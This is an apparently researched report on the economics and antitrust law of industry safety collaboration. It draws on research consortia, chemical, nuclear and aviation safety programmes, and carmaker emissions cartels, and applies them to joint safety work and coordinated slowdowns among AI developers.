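A small change to the AI race game would allow a direct test of how safety collaboration affects players' own safety effort. Suppose that the maximum risk is 60% and that each player's risk is reduced by a percentage equal to half its opponent's share of safe choices. If both players make unsafe choices half the time, this sharing cuts each one's risk from 30% to 22.5%. The benefit would disappear if both responded by making unsafe choices 62% of the time. Researchers could randomly assign pairs to play without sharing, with automatic sharing, or with the option of a binding agreement on safe choices. They could then measure each player's own safety effort by the number of safe choices, and the players' actual safety by the risk of a setback.

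## Field studies of research consortia and industry safety programmes

Several industries have pooled research or safety work for decades, so economists can follow real companies' budgets, accidents and pollution. The best figures on members' own spending come from research consortia that did not work on safety. The safety programmes have better records of accidents and pollution, but hardly anyone has measured what their members spent.

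### SEMATECH and its members' research budgets

In 1987, fourteen American semiconductor companies, including Intel, IBM and Texas Instruments, formed a consortium called SEMATECH to improve how they made chips. They had been losing market share to Japanese producers. Each member paid 1% of its semiconductor sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million a year, and the Department of Defense paid nearly half of the roughly $200 million annual budget. SEMATECH funded some projects jointly, but members could still spend whatever they liked on their own research.

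Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, consider two hypotheses about how a shared research fund affects its members' research spending. Under the "commitment" hypothesis, members commit each other to research whose benefits spread so easily to rivals that each company would otherwise leave it to the others. Their total spending rises, but by no more than the 1% of sales they contribute. Under the "sharing" hypothesis, members stop duplicating experiments, so total spending falls while each company learns as much as before.

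The possible fall depends on how well the consortium's research replaces a member's own:

effective research = own research + θ · consortium's research

Here θ acts as a spillover rate. Suppose 14 members of equal size each pay 1% of sales and the government doubles the total. The consortium then spends the equivalent of 28% of one member's sales. If θ is 0.1, this replaces research worth 2.8% of each member's sales. Each member can therefore pay its 1% and still spend 1.8% of sales less than before, without any loss.

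Irwin and Klenow used the accounts of 71 American companies from 1970 to 1993 to compare consortium members with non-members. They included only companies whose main business was semiconductors, so their sample has six of the 14 members and leaves out giants such as IBM and AT&T.

| Average research spending, share of sales | Before 1988 | From 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 10.5% | 11.4% |
| Non-members | 7.4% | 11.3% |

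Members' research spending rose by less than one percentage point as a share of sales, while non-members' rose by almost four. Some of that gap may come from new, research-heavy companies entering the industry, so Irwin and Klenow adjusted for each company's usual level of research, its age, its previous year's spending and industry-wide changes. After these adjustments, membership lowered research spending by 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points of sales. They estimate the total reduction at about $300 million a year, or 9% of the industry's research, and conclude that the result favours the sharing hypothesis.

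Their estimate also gives a rough idea of how much the pooling was worth. If sharing explains the whole fall, the 1.4-point drop corresponds to a θ of about 0.09. Each dollar the consortium spent would then have replaced about nine cents of research at each member, or $1.20 across all 14. Pooling itself therefore saved fairly little, and members benefited mainly because the government paid half the consortium's costs.

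It is less clear whether members learned as much as before. Irwin and Klenow looked for an effect on productivity, but productivity growth was too erratic for them to detect one. Members' profits rose by 5 to 7 percentage points of sales relative to non-members'. That is several times the saving on research, so something else was probably helping these companies too. If a member's sales were growing fast for other reasons, its ratio of research to sales would fall even if it had cut nothing. But Irwin and Klenow still found a relative decline in members' research when they measured it against assets instead of sales and when they left out Intel, which makes sales growth a less likely explanation.

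Self-selection is harder to rule out. Companies chose whether to join, and those that expected to need less research of their own may have found a common laboratory more attractive. Irwin and Klenow tried to get around this by using company size to predict membership, but size was too poor a predictor to help. Non-members may also have increased their own research to keep up with the consortium, in which case the comparison overstates how much members cut theirs.

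Irwin and Klenow also asked SEMATECH's 14 members how it had affected their research spending, and five replied. Three said that their total spending had not changed, because their contribution to SEMATECH came out of the same budget, and two said that SEMATECH had let them spend less.

SEMATECH at first made equipment makers wait a year before selling non-members anything they had developed with its help. This is roughly what the contest models predict for a coalition that wants to stay ahead. Non-members and equipment makers objected, and SEMATECH dropped the rule in late 1991. By then it was spending about $130 million a year on projects with equipment makers, up from less than $30 million two years earlier. Better equipment eventually reached every chipmaker. Three members left, complaining that SEMATECH had given up developing advanced chipmaking processes in favour of grants to suppliers.

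### Why Japanese consortia had the opposite effect

Branstetter and Sakakibara (1998) report in *Japanese Research Consortia* that Japanese companies that often took part in government-sponsored consortia spent more on research as a result, and also got more out of that research. Both findings held after they allowed for the possibility that more productive companies join more consortia. In the working paper behind the article, Branstetter and Sakakibara (1997) attribute part of the effect to knowledge that passed between consortium members.

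Subsidies can't explain why the Japanese consortia and SEMATECH had different results, because both received them. One likelier reason is that their members shared different things. American chipmakers had each been buying and testing the same new machines, and they no longer had to run those tests once SEMATECH did it for all of them. In Japan, large companies offered lifetime employment, so engineers rarely took what they knew to a competitor. Consortia gave companies knowledge they could hardly get otherwise, and new knowledge often makes a company's next experiment more worthwhile. AI researchers change employers often, so the Japanese case is a poorer guide to AI developers.

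Irwin and Klenow compare members of one consortium with non-members, whereas Branstetter and Sakakibara look at how often companies took part in many different consortia. A company that is expanding its research has more projects to bring to a consortium, and a statistical correction may not remove all of this effect.

*When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?*, a later study by Branstetter and Sakakibara, counted members' patents in the technologies each consortium targeted, before, during and after it ran. Consortia produced more patents when members' research had more potential to spill over, and they worked best on basic research. They did somewhat worse when members competed closely in the same product markets, though this link was weak. The pattern fits d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, in which a joint budget raises research only if enough of that research benefits the rival.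 But patents measure results, so the study doesn't show whether members of the more successful consortia also spent more.

These findings have mixed implications for AI safety. General safety methods probably spill over easily, but the companies that would develop them together sell close substitutes.

### Responsible Care's codes and members

The chemical industry's main American trade association created Responsible Care in 1989. A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people five years earlier and damaged the reputation of every chemical company. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%.

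Members of the association had to adopt six codes with more than 100 management practices, covering areas such as pollution, plant safety and emergency planning. The codes required companies to have programmes for reducing waste but let them choose how much to reduce, so in principle a company could comply by using less office paper. Each company assessed itself once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. One board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and in the programme's first decade it expelled nobody for failing to meet the codes.

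King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, set out two opposing predictions about companies that join a self-regulation programme. The companies might improve because they learn from each other, pick up new norms and feel embarrassed in front of their peers. Or bad performers might join to look like everybody else, and then do less than they would have done under public pressure.

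To compare the two, King and Lenox used the toxic emissions that American plants must report to the government. They studied about 3,600 chemical plants belonging to some 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, and weighted each chemical by how poisonous it is. They then scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below the normal level for a plant of its size and type. They also surveyed business students to find out which company names the public would recognise.

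Large, well-known companies were more likely to join, as were those that did most of their business in chemicals and those that polluted more than others of their size and type. The difference in pollution alone makes a simple comparison of members with non-members misleading, and could make the programme look better or worse than it is. A heavy polluter may have many cheap improvements left to make, so it would improve quickly with or without the programme. It may also pollute heavily because its plants are hard to clean up, so it would improve slowly even if the programme helped.

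In the main comparison, members of Responsible Care reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant. That test depends on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it can easily miss a real effect. King and Lenox are confident only that Responsible Care did not speed up its members' improvement.

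Total toxic emissions still fell by nearly half over the period. Non-members improved faster after 1990 than before, while members improved at about the same rate as before. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped non-members improve more than it helped members, perhaps because campaigners turned their attention to the companies that hadn't joined.

### Pollution rose while accidents fell

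Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) later tried to address self-selection directly in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, which followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They estimate that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants owned by non-members. Pollution across all the plants was falling by 4% a year, so the increase offset about four years of that decline.

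The study looks for reasons a company might join Responsible Care that have nothing to do with the plant being studied. For example, if regulators in New Jersey put pressure on a company over its plant there, the company has more reason to join, and joining also brings in its Louisiana plant, though nobody in Louisiana applied any pressure. If pollution in Louisiana then changes, membership is probably the cause. The method assumes that the company doesn't transfer cleaner techniques from New Jersey to Louisiana. That is a strange assumption, because the programme was supposed to spread good techniques, though the study's statistical tests gave no sign of a problem.

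The size of the increase is uncertain. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's earlier version, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, covered fewer plants and measured pollution per employee. Its main estimate was not statistically significant and ranged from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase. Members' plants appeared about 20% worse than others before correcting for self-selection, and 3% to 5% worse after, so most of the apparent harm reflected which kinds of companies joined. Neither version found evidence of a substantial reduction in pollution.

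By contrast, *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimates that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69%. A second method, which matches members' plants with non-members' plants with similar recorded characteristics, gives a much smaller fall of 0.66 per 100 plants.

The smaller estimate is easier to believe. In the raw data, members' plants had more accidents than other plants. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's presentation, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, gives the rates behind the larger estimate.

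| Serious accidents per 100 plants a year | |
|---|---|
| Non-members' plants, observed | 1.12 |
| Members' plants, observed | 1.59 |
| Members' plants with the programme, estimated | 1.32 |
| Members' plants without the programme, estimated | 4.31 |

For the larger estimate to be right, members' plants would have to be almost four times as accident-prone as other plants without the programme. The same method also gives inconsistent results. It implies that without the programme members would have had 6.70 accidents per 100 plants of the kind that the codes address, but only 4.31 accidents of all kinds, a total that should include them. The data contain only 304 accidents, and the larger effect is statistically significant only by a lenient standard. The matching estimate implies that members would have had about 2.25 accidents per 100 plants without the programme, and that the programme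 prevented a little under a third of these.

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran attribute the contrast with pollution to differences in what each improvement costs a company and how the company benefits. An accident can kill or injure a company's own workers, damage its plant and raise its insurance and liability costs. Managers can prevent some accidents fairly cheaply by being more attentive, and workers have a strong reason to help. Cutting pollution usually means buying new equipment, and many of the chemicals were unregulated, so a company that emitted less of them gained little. This explanation is plausible, but they offer it after the fact and don't test it.

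Peer pressure and shared advice seem to have strengthened companies' existing motive to prevent accidents without creating one to cut pollution. This fits the economic models, in which firms that compete for customers do nothing to prevent harm that falls only on outsiders. If AI developers are similar, collaboration should do more to prevent failures that lose them customers or bring lawsuits than to reduce dangers that fall mostly on other people.

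None of these studies measured what members spent on safety or pollution control. The fall in accidents might have come from larger safety budgets or from better use of existing ones. Higher pollution might mean members cut their spending once the programme protected their image, but it could also have come from changes in what they produced.

From 2005, the association also required outside auditors to certify its members. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, compared accidents at 1,136 members' and non-members' plants before and after the change, using data from 1996 to 2010. They found no statistically significant effect. Members may already have made the cheap improvements, and serious accidents are so rare that a modest benefit would be hard to detect.

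Responsible Care may instead have reduced the harm that chemical companies suffered from one another's accidents. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King find that this harm increased after a major crisis but decreased once the industry had formed its self-regulatory body. This was a clear gain for the companies, but it is less clearly good for safety, because a company that suffers less from its rivals' accidents has less reason to help prevent them.

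### How INPO inspects and ranks nuclear plants

Before the Three Mile Island accident, American nuclear operators had no reliable way to warn each other about near misses. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water. They caught the mistake in time. Eighteen months later the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island. The operators there hadn't heard about Davis-Besse and made the same mistake, and part of the reactor core melted.

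The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) now collects reports of such events, works out what went wrong and sends recommendations to every plant. Its inspectors later check whether the plant has acted on them. At least at first, these recommendations add to a plant's own safety work, since it may need to replace a valve or retrain a crew.

About every two years, a team of INPO staff and experienced people from other operators spends around two weeks at each plant. They watch control-room crews, maintenance work and training, then grade the plant from 1 (best) to 5. INPO doesn't publish the grades. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the main study of INPO, Joseph Rees describes closed meetings where its president showed the industry's chief executives each company's latest grade by name. The chemical association also relied on embarrassing its members, but they graded themselves.

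The operators also face financial pressure through an insurer they jointly own, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums. Under the federal Price-Anderson Act, if an accident causes more damage than the plant's own liability insurance covers, every reactor operator in the country must contribute, up to a fixed amount per reactor. One operator's carelessness can therefore cost the others money as well as damage their reputations. This arrangement is close to the common insurer that Trout proposes for AI developers.

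The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) backs up INPO's efforts with its power to close a plant. Rees called the regulator the "gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox report that INPO has twice chosen to show the NRC its assessment of a plant. The NRC then did its own inspection, and in one case it ordered a shutdown.

Rees considers INPO highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents, and the fall in automatic reactor shutdowns is consistent with that. The average American reactor had about seven a year in 1980 and about one a year by the mid-1990s. But the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, operators gained experience and equipment improved. How much INPO contributed is unknown because every operator is a member, which leaves no non-members for comparison. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger mention this problem as one reason for studying Responsible Care instead. Universal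 membership does remove the self-selection that would occur if more careful companies were more likely to join.

INPO's effect on spending is just as hard to isolate. Plants' operating costs rose steeply in the 1980s, so operators did not use INPO as an excuse to economise. But much of the increase came from new federal requirements, and no study seems to have separated their effect from INPO's.

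Peer inspections also miss problems. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, the plant where a valve stuck in 1977, found that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the reactor's lid. Neither INPO nor the NRC had noticed it.

King and Lenox point out that nuclear operators were few and that regulation limited competition between them. A typical operator in the 1980s sold electricity in its own territory and could pass on reasonable costs to its customers. It therefore lost no sales by helping another plant and could spend more on safety without becoming uncompetitive. AI developers have neither advantage, so the same rules would probably achieve less among them than INPO's record suggests.

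### Incident reports and shared data in aviation

In December 1974, a TWA flight approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood how low they could safely descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

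The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airlines, set up a system in 1975 for pilots and others to report safety problems. Pilots were reluctant to report to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which had no power to punish anyone, took over the reports in 1976. NASA removes names and other identifying details, then sends out warnings about hazards. If a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days, the FAA normally won't impose a penalty. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

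Airlines added schemes of their own. In one, employees report mistakes to a committee of the company, the union and the FAA. In another, airlines analyse flight-recorder data from ordinary flights, for instance to find airports where pilots often come in too fast. Since 2007 a national programme has combined such data from many airlines. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, holds the data, so an airline can compare itself with the industry without seeing any particular rival's results.

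This is the simplest form of pooling, but no study seems to have measured whether it leads airlines to spend more or less on safety.

The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a group of airlines, manufacturers, unions and government agencies, began work in the late 1990s, aiming to cut the risk of dying on an American commercial flight by 80% in ten years. It reported a fall of 83%. Over the same period, airlines installed better warnings against flying into the ground and retired older aircraft, and pilots trained in better simulators. Shared data helped the team choose what to work on, but the 83% fall reflects the combined effect of all the changes in that period.

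The number of reports cannot stand in for the number of accidents, because reports go up both when flying becomes more dangerous and when pilots come to trust the reporting system. An airline with a good safety culture may therefore file more reports than a careless one. Some of the schemes are also voluntary, and careful airlines may well join first, which would make the schemes look more effective than they are.

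Fatal crashes are too rare to show reliably whether a safety programme works. If a programme halved the true rate from two a year to one, investigators would expect five crashes over five years instead of ten. But even if the programme did nothing, there would be about a 7% chance of five or fewer crashes. Anyone who judges a collaboration between AI developers by counting disasters will have the same problem, probably with fewer events to count.

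The stronger evidence for sharing comes from individual cases. Investigators can often trace a changed chart or procedure to particular reports, and the TWA crash shows what can happen when a warning doesn't arrive. These cases show that information from other airlines raises effective safety, but not by how much.

### Inspection, penalties and liability

The three safety programmes put pressure on their members in quite different ways.

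| | Responsible Care, before 2005 | INPO | Aviation data sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Companies assess themselves | Teams from INPO and other operators | None by the sharing schemes, but the FAA inspects airlines |
| Penalties | Expulsion in theory | Higher premiums, low grades shown to peers, referral to the NRC | Waived for honest mistakes |
| Shared liability | Reputation only | All operators pay for a large accident | Reputation only |
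| Outside regulation | Separate from the programme | The NRC can act on INPO's findings | The FAA funds the reporting system and takes part in other schemes |
| Non-members for comparison | Many | None | Few |
| Members' safety spending | Not measured | Rose, cause unclear | Not measured |
| Outcomes | Pollution no better or worse, accidents probably fewer | Large improvement, cause unclear | Large improvement, cause unclear |

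King and Lenox conclude that an industry programme probably needs explicit penalties, administered by informed outsiders. The contrast between the chemical and nuclear programmes supports this, but these are only two cases, and they differ in many ways. The nuclear industry had stricter regulation, less competition and far fewer companies, and any of these could account for much of its better record. Accidents at chemical plants also fell with hardly any penalties, which is evidence against the strongest version of the claim.

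Aviation suggests that whether penalties help depends on what members are supposed to do. An airline's pilots have to volunteer information that nobody else has, and a threat of punishment would keep them quiet. Penalties are more useful when a chemical company signs a code that commits it to spending money, because without inspection it can keep the good reputation and not spend the money. Aviation programmes can be lenient about reports because the FAA separately enforces minimum standards for airlines.

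King and Lenox note that antitrust rules often limit how far members of an association can punish each other for breaking a collective agreement. These limits have some justification, since rivals can also use common rules to hold each other back, as carmakers did with emissions technology. An outside regulator can impose penalties without raising suspicion of collusion, which may be one reason INPO took its most serious cases to the NRC.

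The standards authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would both set rules for reporting incidents and accredit the auditors who check its members. The FAA, which regulates American aviation, had a similar dual role when it first collected pilots' reports itself, but it gave this up within about a year because pilots didn't trust the arrangement. An AI company's staff might be just as reluctant to report a near miss to a body that could help take away the company's certification.

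## Competition cases on joint safety and emissions work

Competition authorities have twice accused carmakers of using joint engineering work to hold back cleaner exhausts. As with many AI dangers, much of the harm from car emissions falls on people who never bought the product. Both times, the carmakers had good reasons to work together, and the authorities objected to only part of what they did, mainly agreements that weakened each company's incentive to outdo its rivals.

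### The American smog case

In the early 1950s researchers identified cars as a major source of smog. American carmakers responded in 1955 with a cross-licensing agreement that let each use the others' patents on pollution-control devices. They also exchanged technical data through a committee of their trade association, the Automobile Manufacturers Association. The federal government encouraged carmakers to work together on these devices, according to Time's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy*.

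Besides pooling results, the carmakers used the committee to give each other a veto. *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (Judge Real, 1973) describes an agreement that no company would publish its development data or offer a finished device to the public unless the others agreed.

A carmaker that develops a device before its rivals can normally advertise it. It can also prove to regulators that the device works, and they may then require every carmaker to fit one. Under the veto, a company needed its rivals' consent to do either. It had less to gain from developing a device first and less to fear from a rival that did, so it had less reason to spend money on the problem.

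In January 1969 the Justice Department sued the association and four carmakers: General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors. It accused them of conspiring to eliminate competition in developing and installing pollution controls, and in buying patents from outsiders. An outside inventor can usually get a better price when buyers compete, so if the buyers act together, inventors earn less and have less reason to work on the problem.

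A grand jury investigated for eighteen months without indicting anyone, according to the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1970). The government and the carmakers then settled the civil suit with a consent decree, a court order that both sides accept, so the evidence never went to trial. The carmakers refused any clause admitting liability. The court approved the decree in October 1969, and the U.S. Supreme Court affirmed the judgment the next year.

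The most specific claims of delay come from later lawsuits by states and cities. One claim concerned positive crankcase ventilation, which sends gases that leak into the crankcase back to the cylinders to burn. The plaintiffs said the carmakers could have fitted it from the 1960 model year, but waited until 1961 in California and 1963 in the rest of the country. Judge Real assumed that the carmakers had made some agreement to delay, because he only had to decide whether antitrust law offered the remedy the plaintiffs wanted, mainly that the carmakers refit old cars at their own expense. He ruled that it didn't and dismissed 34 suits. In his view, the smog came from carmakers competing to sell cars, and antitrust law exists to protect competition.

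No court established how much the carmakers would have spent on pollution controls without the veto. The plaintiffs' lawyers told Real that the companies were now "competing like crazy", which suggests that the decree increased their effort. But Congress also passed much stricter emission limits in 1970, which would probably have increased it anyway.

The 1969 decree restricted both the veto and some of the pooling. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982), it stopped the companies from sharing confidential information on emission controls and from taking joint positions before regulators. But Real wrote that the cross-licensing agreement was not illegal in itself.

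The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California later revised the decree. Its *Modified Final Judgment* (1982) still barred the carmakers from agreeing to limit devices, delay their installation or withhold individual statements from regulators. But it dropped the general ban on sharing confidential information and expressly allowed joint research that was otherwise lawful. Companies had to send the Justice Department a copy of certain agreements, including any that restricted publicity about their research. They also had to give anyone who asked a free licence to the older patents they had shared with each other.

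### German carmakers and the size of a tank

Many diesel cars clean their exhaust by injecting AdBlue, a solution of urea that breaks down harmful nitrogen oxides. Within limits, a car that injects more AdBlue removes more of these gases, but its driver has to refill the tank sooner. A larger tank needs refilling less often but takes up more space and adds weight.

The European Commission's *Case AT.40178* (2021) concerned Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche. From June 2009 to October 2014, they coordinated the size of their AdBlue tanks and the distance a car could travel between refills, and exchanged their assumptions about average AdBlue consumption.

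Tank size and distance together limit how much AdBlue a car can use:

average use = tank size / distance between refills

In a hypothetical example, a 16-litre tank that has to last 16,000 kilometres allows 1 litre per 1,000 kilometres. A carmaker that wanted to use 1.5 litres over the same distance would need a 24-litre tank or have to ask customers to refill about every 10,700 kilometres. Carmakers that have agreed on tank sizes and refill distances can therefore be fairly sure that no rival will clean exhaust much better than they do.

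According to the Commission, as quoted by DieselNet, the agreement removed uncertainty about "over-fulfilment", meaning cleaning exhaust more than the law required. The carmakers didn't need a veto like the American one, because knowing that rivals would hold back was enough for each to do the same. This can also happen in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but here the carmakers were holding back protection for the public.

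The evidence against the German carmakers was stronger than in the American case. Kramer Levin's *Car Emissions Case* reports that Daimler told the Commission about the cartel and received full immunity, and that the others settled. Settling with the Commission requires a company to admit its part in the infringement. IAAF's *European Commission fines car manufacturers 875 million for restricting competition* reports the Commission's finding that the carmakers had avoided competing on better emissions cleaning for over five years, although the technology was available.

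The Commission treated the agreement as harmful to competition by its nature, so it didn't have to prove that any particular car would otherwise have been cleaner. The case therefore gives no figure for how much the carmakers cut their own effort or how much extra pollution resulted. The Commission fined BMW and the Volkswagen group a total of €875 million. This was the first European cartel decision based only on a restriction of technical development, without any price fixing or division of customers.

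According to Wolters Kluwer's *Uncharted legal territory*, in 2019 the Commission accused the carmakers of limiting AdBlue systems from 2006 and particulate filters for petrol cars from 2009. The final decision covers neither the filters nor the earlier years.

On the day of the decision, the European Commission's competition department sent a letter listing eight other kinds of joint work on AdBlue systems that it saw no reason to investigate further. The table shows six of them. Its last column adds similar work by AI developers, which the department did not consider.

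| Carmakers' joint work | Why the department left it alone | Similar work on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Software for dosing AdBlue | Each carmaker set it up separately for its own models | A common testing tool that each developer adapts |
| Focusing joint research on liquid AdBlue systems | Each could still develop and sell other technologies | Joint research on one method of detecting deception |
| Quality requirements for parts | They were minimums, and each carmaker could demand more | A minimum set of tests before release |
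| A standard opening for refilling the tank | It saved money and did not seem to make cleaning worse | A standard format for incident reports |
| Planning the supply of AdBlue | Carmakers shared demand figures only in anonymous, combined form | Incident statistics from a neutral body |
| A common position on future laws | It aimed only to influence legislation | Joint proposals for safety laws |

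The letter gives the department's view and is not a formal Commission decision. It is still useful for AI developers because it deals with the same companies, the same technology and some of the same years as the illegal agreement. The carmakers were allowed to build the cleaning system together but not to agree on how well it would clean.

### Sharing a method and agreeing on a limit

Shared dosing software probably let each carmaker spend less on its own software without cleaning exhaust any less effectively. The agreement on tanks also saved money, but it left exhaust dirtier than it would otherwise have been. Both savings would appear in the companies' accounts as lower spending on emission controls. To learn whether the air was getting worse, an observer would have to find out whether each company was still free to clean exhaust better than its rivals, advertise that and sell the cleaner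 cars.

The German case also shows how a minimum standard can become a maximum. The law set the minimum, and the carmakers' agreement removed the risk that a rival would go beyond it. The same could happen to the standards that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning. For example, a standard might require at least 30 days of safety testing before release. A developer has a reason to test for longer if it thinks a rival may test for 60 days and advertise the fact. That reason disappears if all the developers tell each other that they plan to stop at 30 days, even though the standard still allows longer testing.

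Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) proposes standards with government oversight and a market that rewards companies for exceeding the minimum. Public test scores might provide that reward if customers cared about them. In the models of joint research, however, a joint budget tends to cut the work that wins customers from rivals. Developers that set their safety efforts together might therefore prefer to publish only whether each had passed, rather than scores that customers could compare.

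Developers could also agree to limit their speed. Their own safety effort could rise if they agreed to release nothing before 30 days of testing, but it could fall if they agreed to test for no more than 30 days. Both agreements restrict competition, so American law may treat both with suspicion.

### How American law would treat AI collaboration

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Felstead (2026) explains in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that courts apply it in two main ways. Some agreements, such as those to fix prices or divide up customers, are illegal per se, which means courts condemn them without weighing their benefits. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, by comparing the harm to competition with the benefits.

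Sharing technical findings is probably the safest form of collaboration under antitrust law. In 2014 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department, which both enforce that law, said that sharing technical information about cyber threats was very unlikely to reduce competition. They distinguished it from sharing prices, output or business plans. Information about a new way around a chatbot's safeguards closely resembles information about a cyber threat. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cautions that the 2014 statement doesn't necessarily cover coordination on the pace of development, capabilities or release dates.

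The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research some protection. Courts must judge qualifying joint ventures by the rule of reason, and a venture that loses pays only for the damage it caused instead of the usual three times that amount. Felstead thinks well-designed safety collaborations could qualify, since the law covers experiments, prototype testing and the exchange of research information.

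A jointly funded safety laboratory could therefore set its own budget with fairly little legal risk. An agreement on how much each developer may spend on its own safety team would be much riskier, because it would resemble the carmakers' limits on each other's effort. Yet in some of the economic models, only this second kind of agreement makes up for the safety lost through pooling.

The act does not protect agreements that restrict output, so it might not protect a coordinated pause. In such a pause, developers would tell each other when a model failed a safety threshold, then all stop developing similar models until they had adequate safeguards. Felstead thinks this could be the most practical and useful safety measure available, but says a court could readily see it as a restriction of output.

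Even under the rule of reason, the developers might not be able to defend a pause by showing that it prevented a disaster. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's claim that it had to ban competitive bidding to keep buildings safe. An antitrust expert quoted anonymously in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) says this decision arguably stops courts from accepting benefits unrelated to competition as a justification for reducing competition. If so, developers would have to argue that the pause helped competition, for instance by preventing an accident that would have destroyed public demand for AI.

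### The case for clearer rules

Felstead argues that legal uncertainty deters even collaboration that courts would allow. A company that takes part bears the risk of a lawsuit, while much of the safety benefit goes to others. Brookings cites a case on criminal penalties in which the Supreme Court recognised that cautious businesses may avoid useful conduct because it is close to being illegal.

The evidence that this has happened in AI is thin. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* notes that Anthropic had asked regulators for guidance by 2024. Felstead suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may have tested only each other's public models in 2025 because they feared scrutiny. But they had other reasons to be careful with unreleased models, such as protecting trade secrets.

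He proposes that Congress extend the joint research act to cover restrictions on output that demonstrably reduce a risk. The process would have to be transparent, temporary and open to review, and could apply only to specific triggers, such as a newly discovered dangerous capability. He also suggests that Congress could exempt the exchange of AI safety information, as it did for cyber threat information in 2015. That exemption would help developers pool results, but it would not help with a pause.

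Without new legislation, the FTC and the Justice Department could restore the guidelines on collaboration between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024, and add safe harbours for AI safety research. Developers could also ask the Justice Department for a business review, in which it gives its view of a specific plan in advance. Felstead considers this more onerous for the companies, but officials would see the actual terms of the agreement, and in the carmakers' cases the terms decided whether joint work was a problem.

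### Amodei's request and OpenAI's answer

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for AI companies to slow development, warning that AI agents might be able to shut down the internet in as little as six months. He wrote that the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. The race models give him some support, because in them a joint slowdown achieves much more than one developer's restraint.

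OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, disagreed that the companies needed a waiver to talk about safety. He said OpenAI had already been working on it with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. Several current and former officials also doubt that companies need an exemption to cooperate on safety. Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the Justice Department's antitrust division, said antitrust law doesn't prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety. Stanley Woodward, who runs the division now, said any frontier lab with a concern could have a meeting.

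Much of this disagreement arises because Lehane and Amodei are discussing different conduct. Lehane is probably right that companies can discuss attacks, tests and safeguards without a waiver. But Amodei wanted a slower pace, and an agreement among three leading developers to delay their models carries far more legal risk than exchanging test results. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, which is a larger request than a waiver for conversations.

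### Barriers to smaller rivals

Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He was giving a personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic. He was concerned that regulation would keep new competitors out while the exemption let the established companies stop competing with each other. Ferguson isn't opposed to all guidance, since in 2024 he voted against withdrawing the collaboration guidelines.

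Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, described the proposal as another attempt by Silicon Valley's established companies to shape regulation. He argued that a small group of commercially aligned companies shouldn't write the rules under the protection of an antitrust waiver. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse.

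Safety rules can put small companies at a disadvantage even if nobody intends it. If the agreed audits cost each developer $5 million a year, they would take up 0.05% of revenue at a company that earns $10 billion, but 5% at one that earns $100 million. Established developers could also design tests that suit their own systems, or keep shared findings from companies outside the group.

Gomez has a commercial interest in keeping the market open, and Anthropic may have one in slowing it down. We can't infer the effect on safety from either interest. In some of the race models, fewer competitors make the race safer, so a barrier to entry could have a benefit that antitrust law wouldn't recognise. But a small developer may become the weakest link if it stays in the market without access to the shared findings.

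Open access would reduce both problems. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* argues that pooled computing power for safety testing could support smaller laboratories. The American decree's free patent licences are a precedent for letting outsiders use what leading companies have developed together. But access to findings wouldn't remove Ferguson's objection to an agreed slowdown, because the leading companies would still be deciding together how fast to compete.

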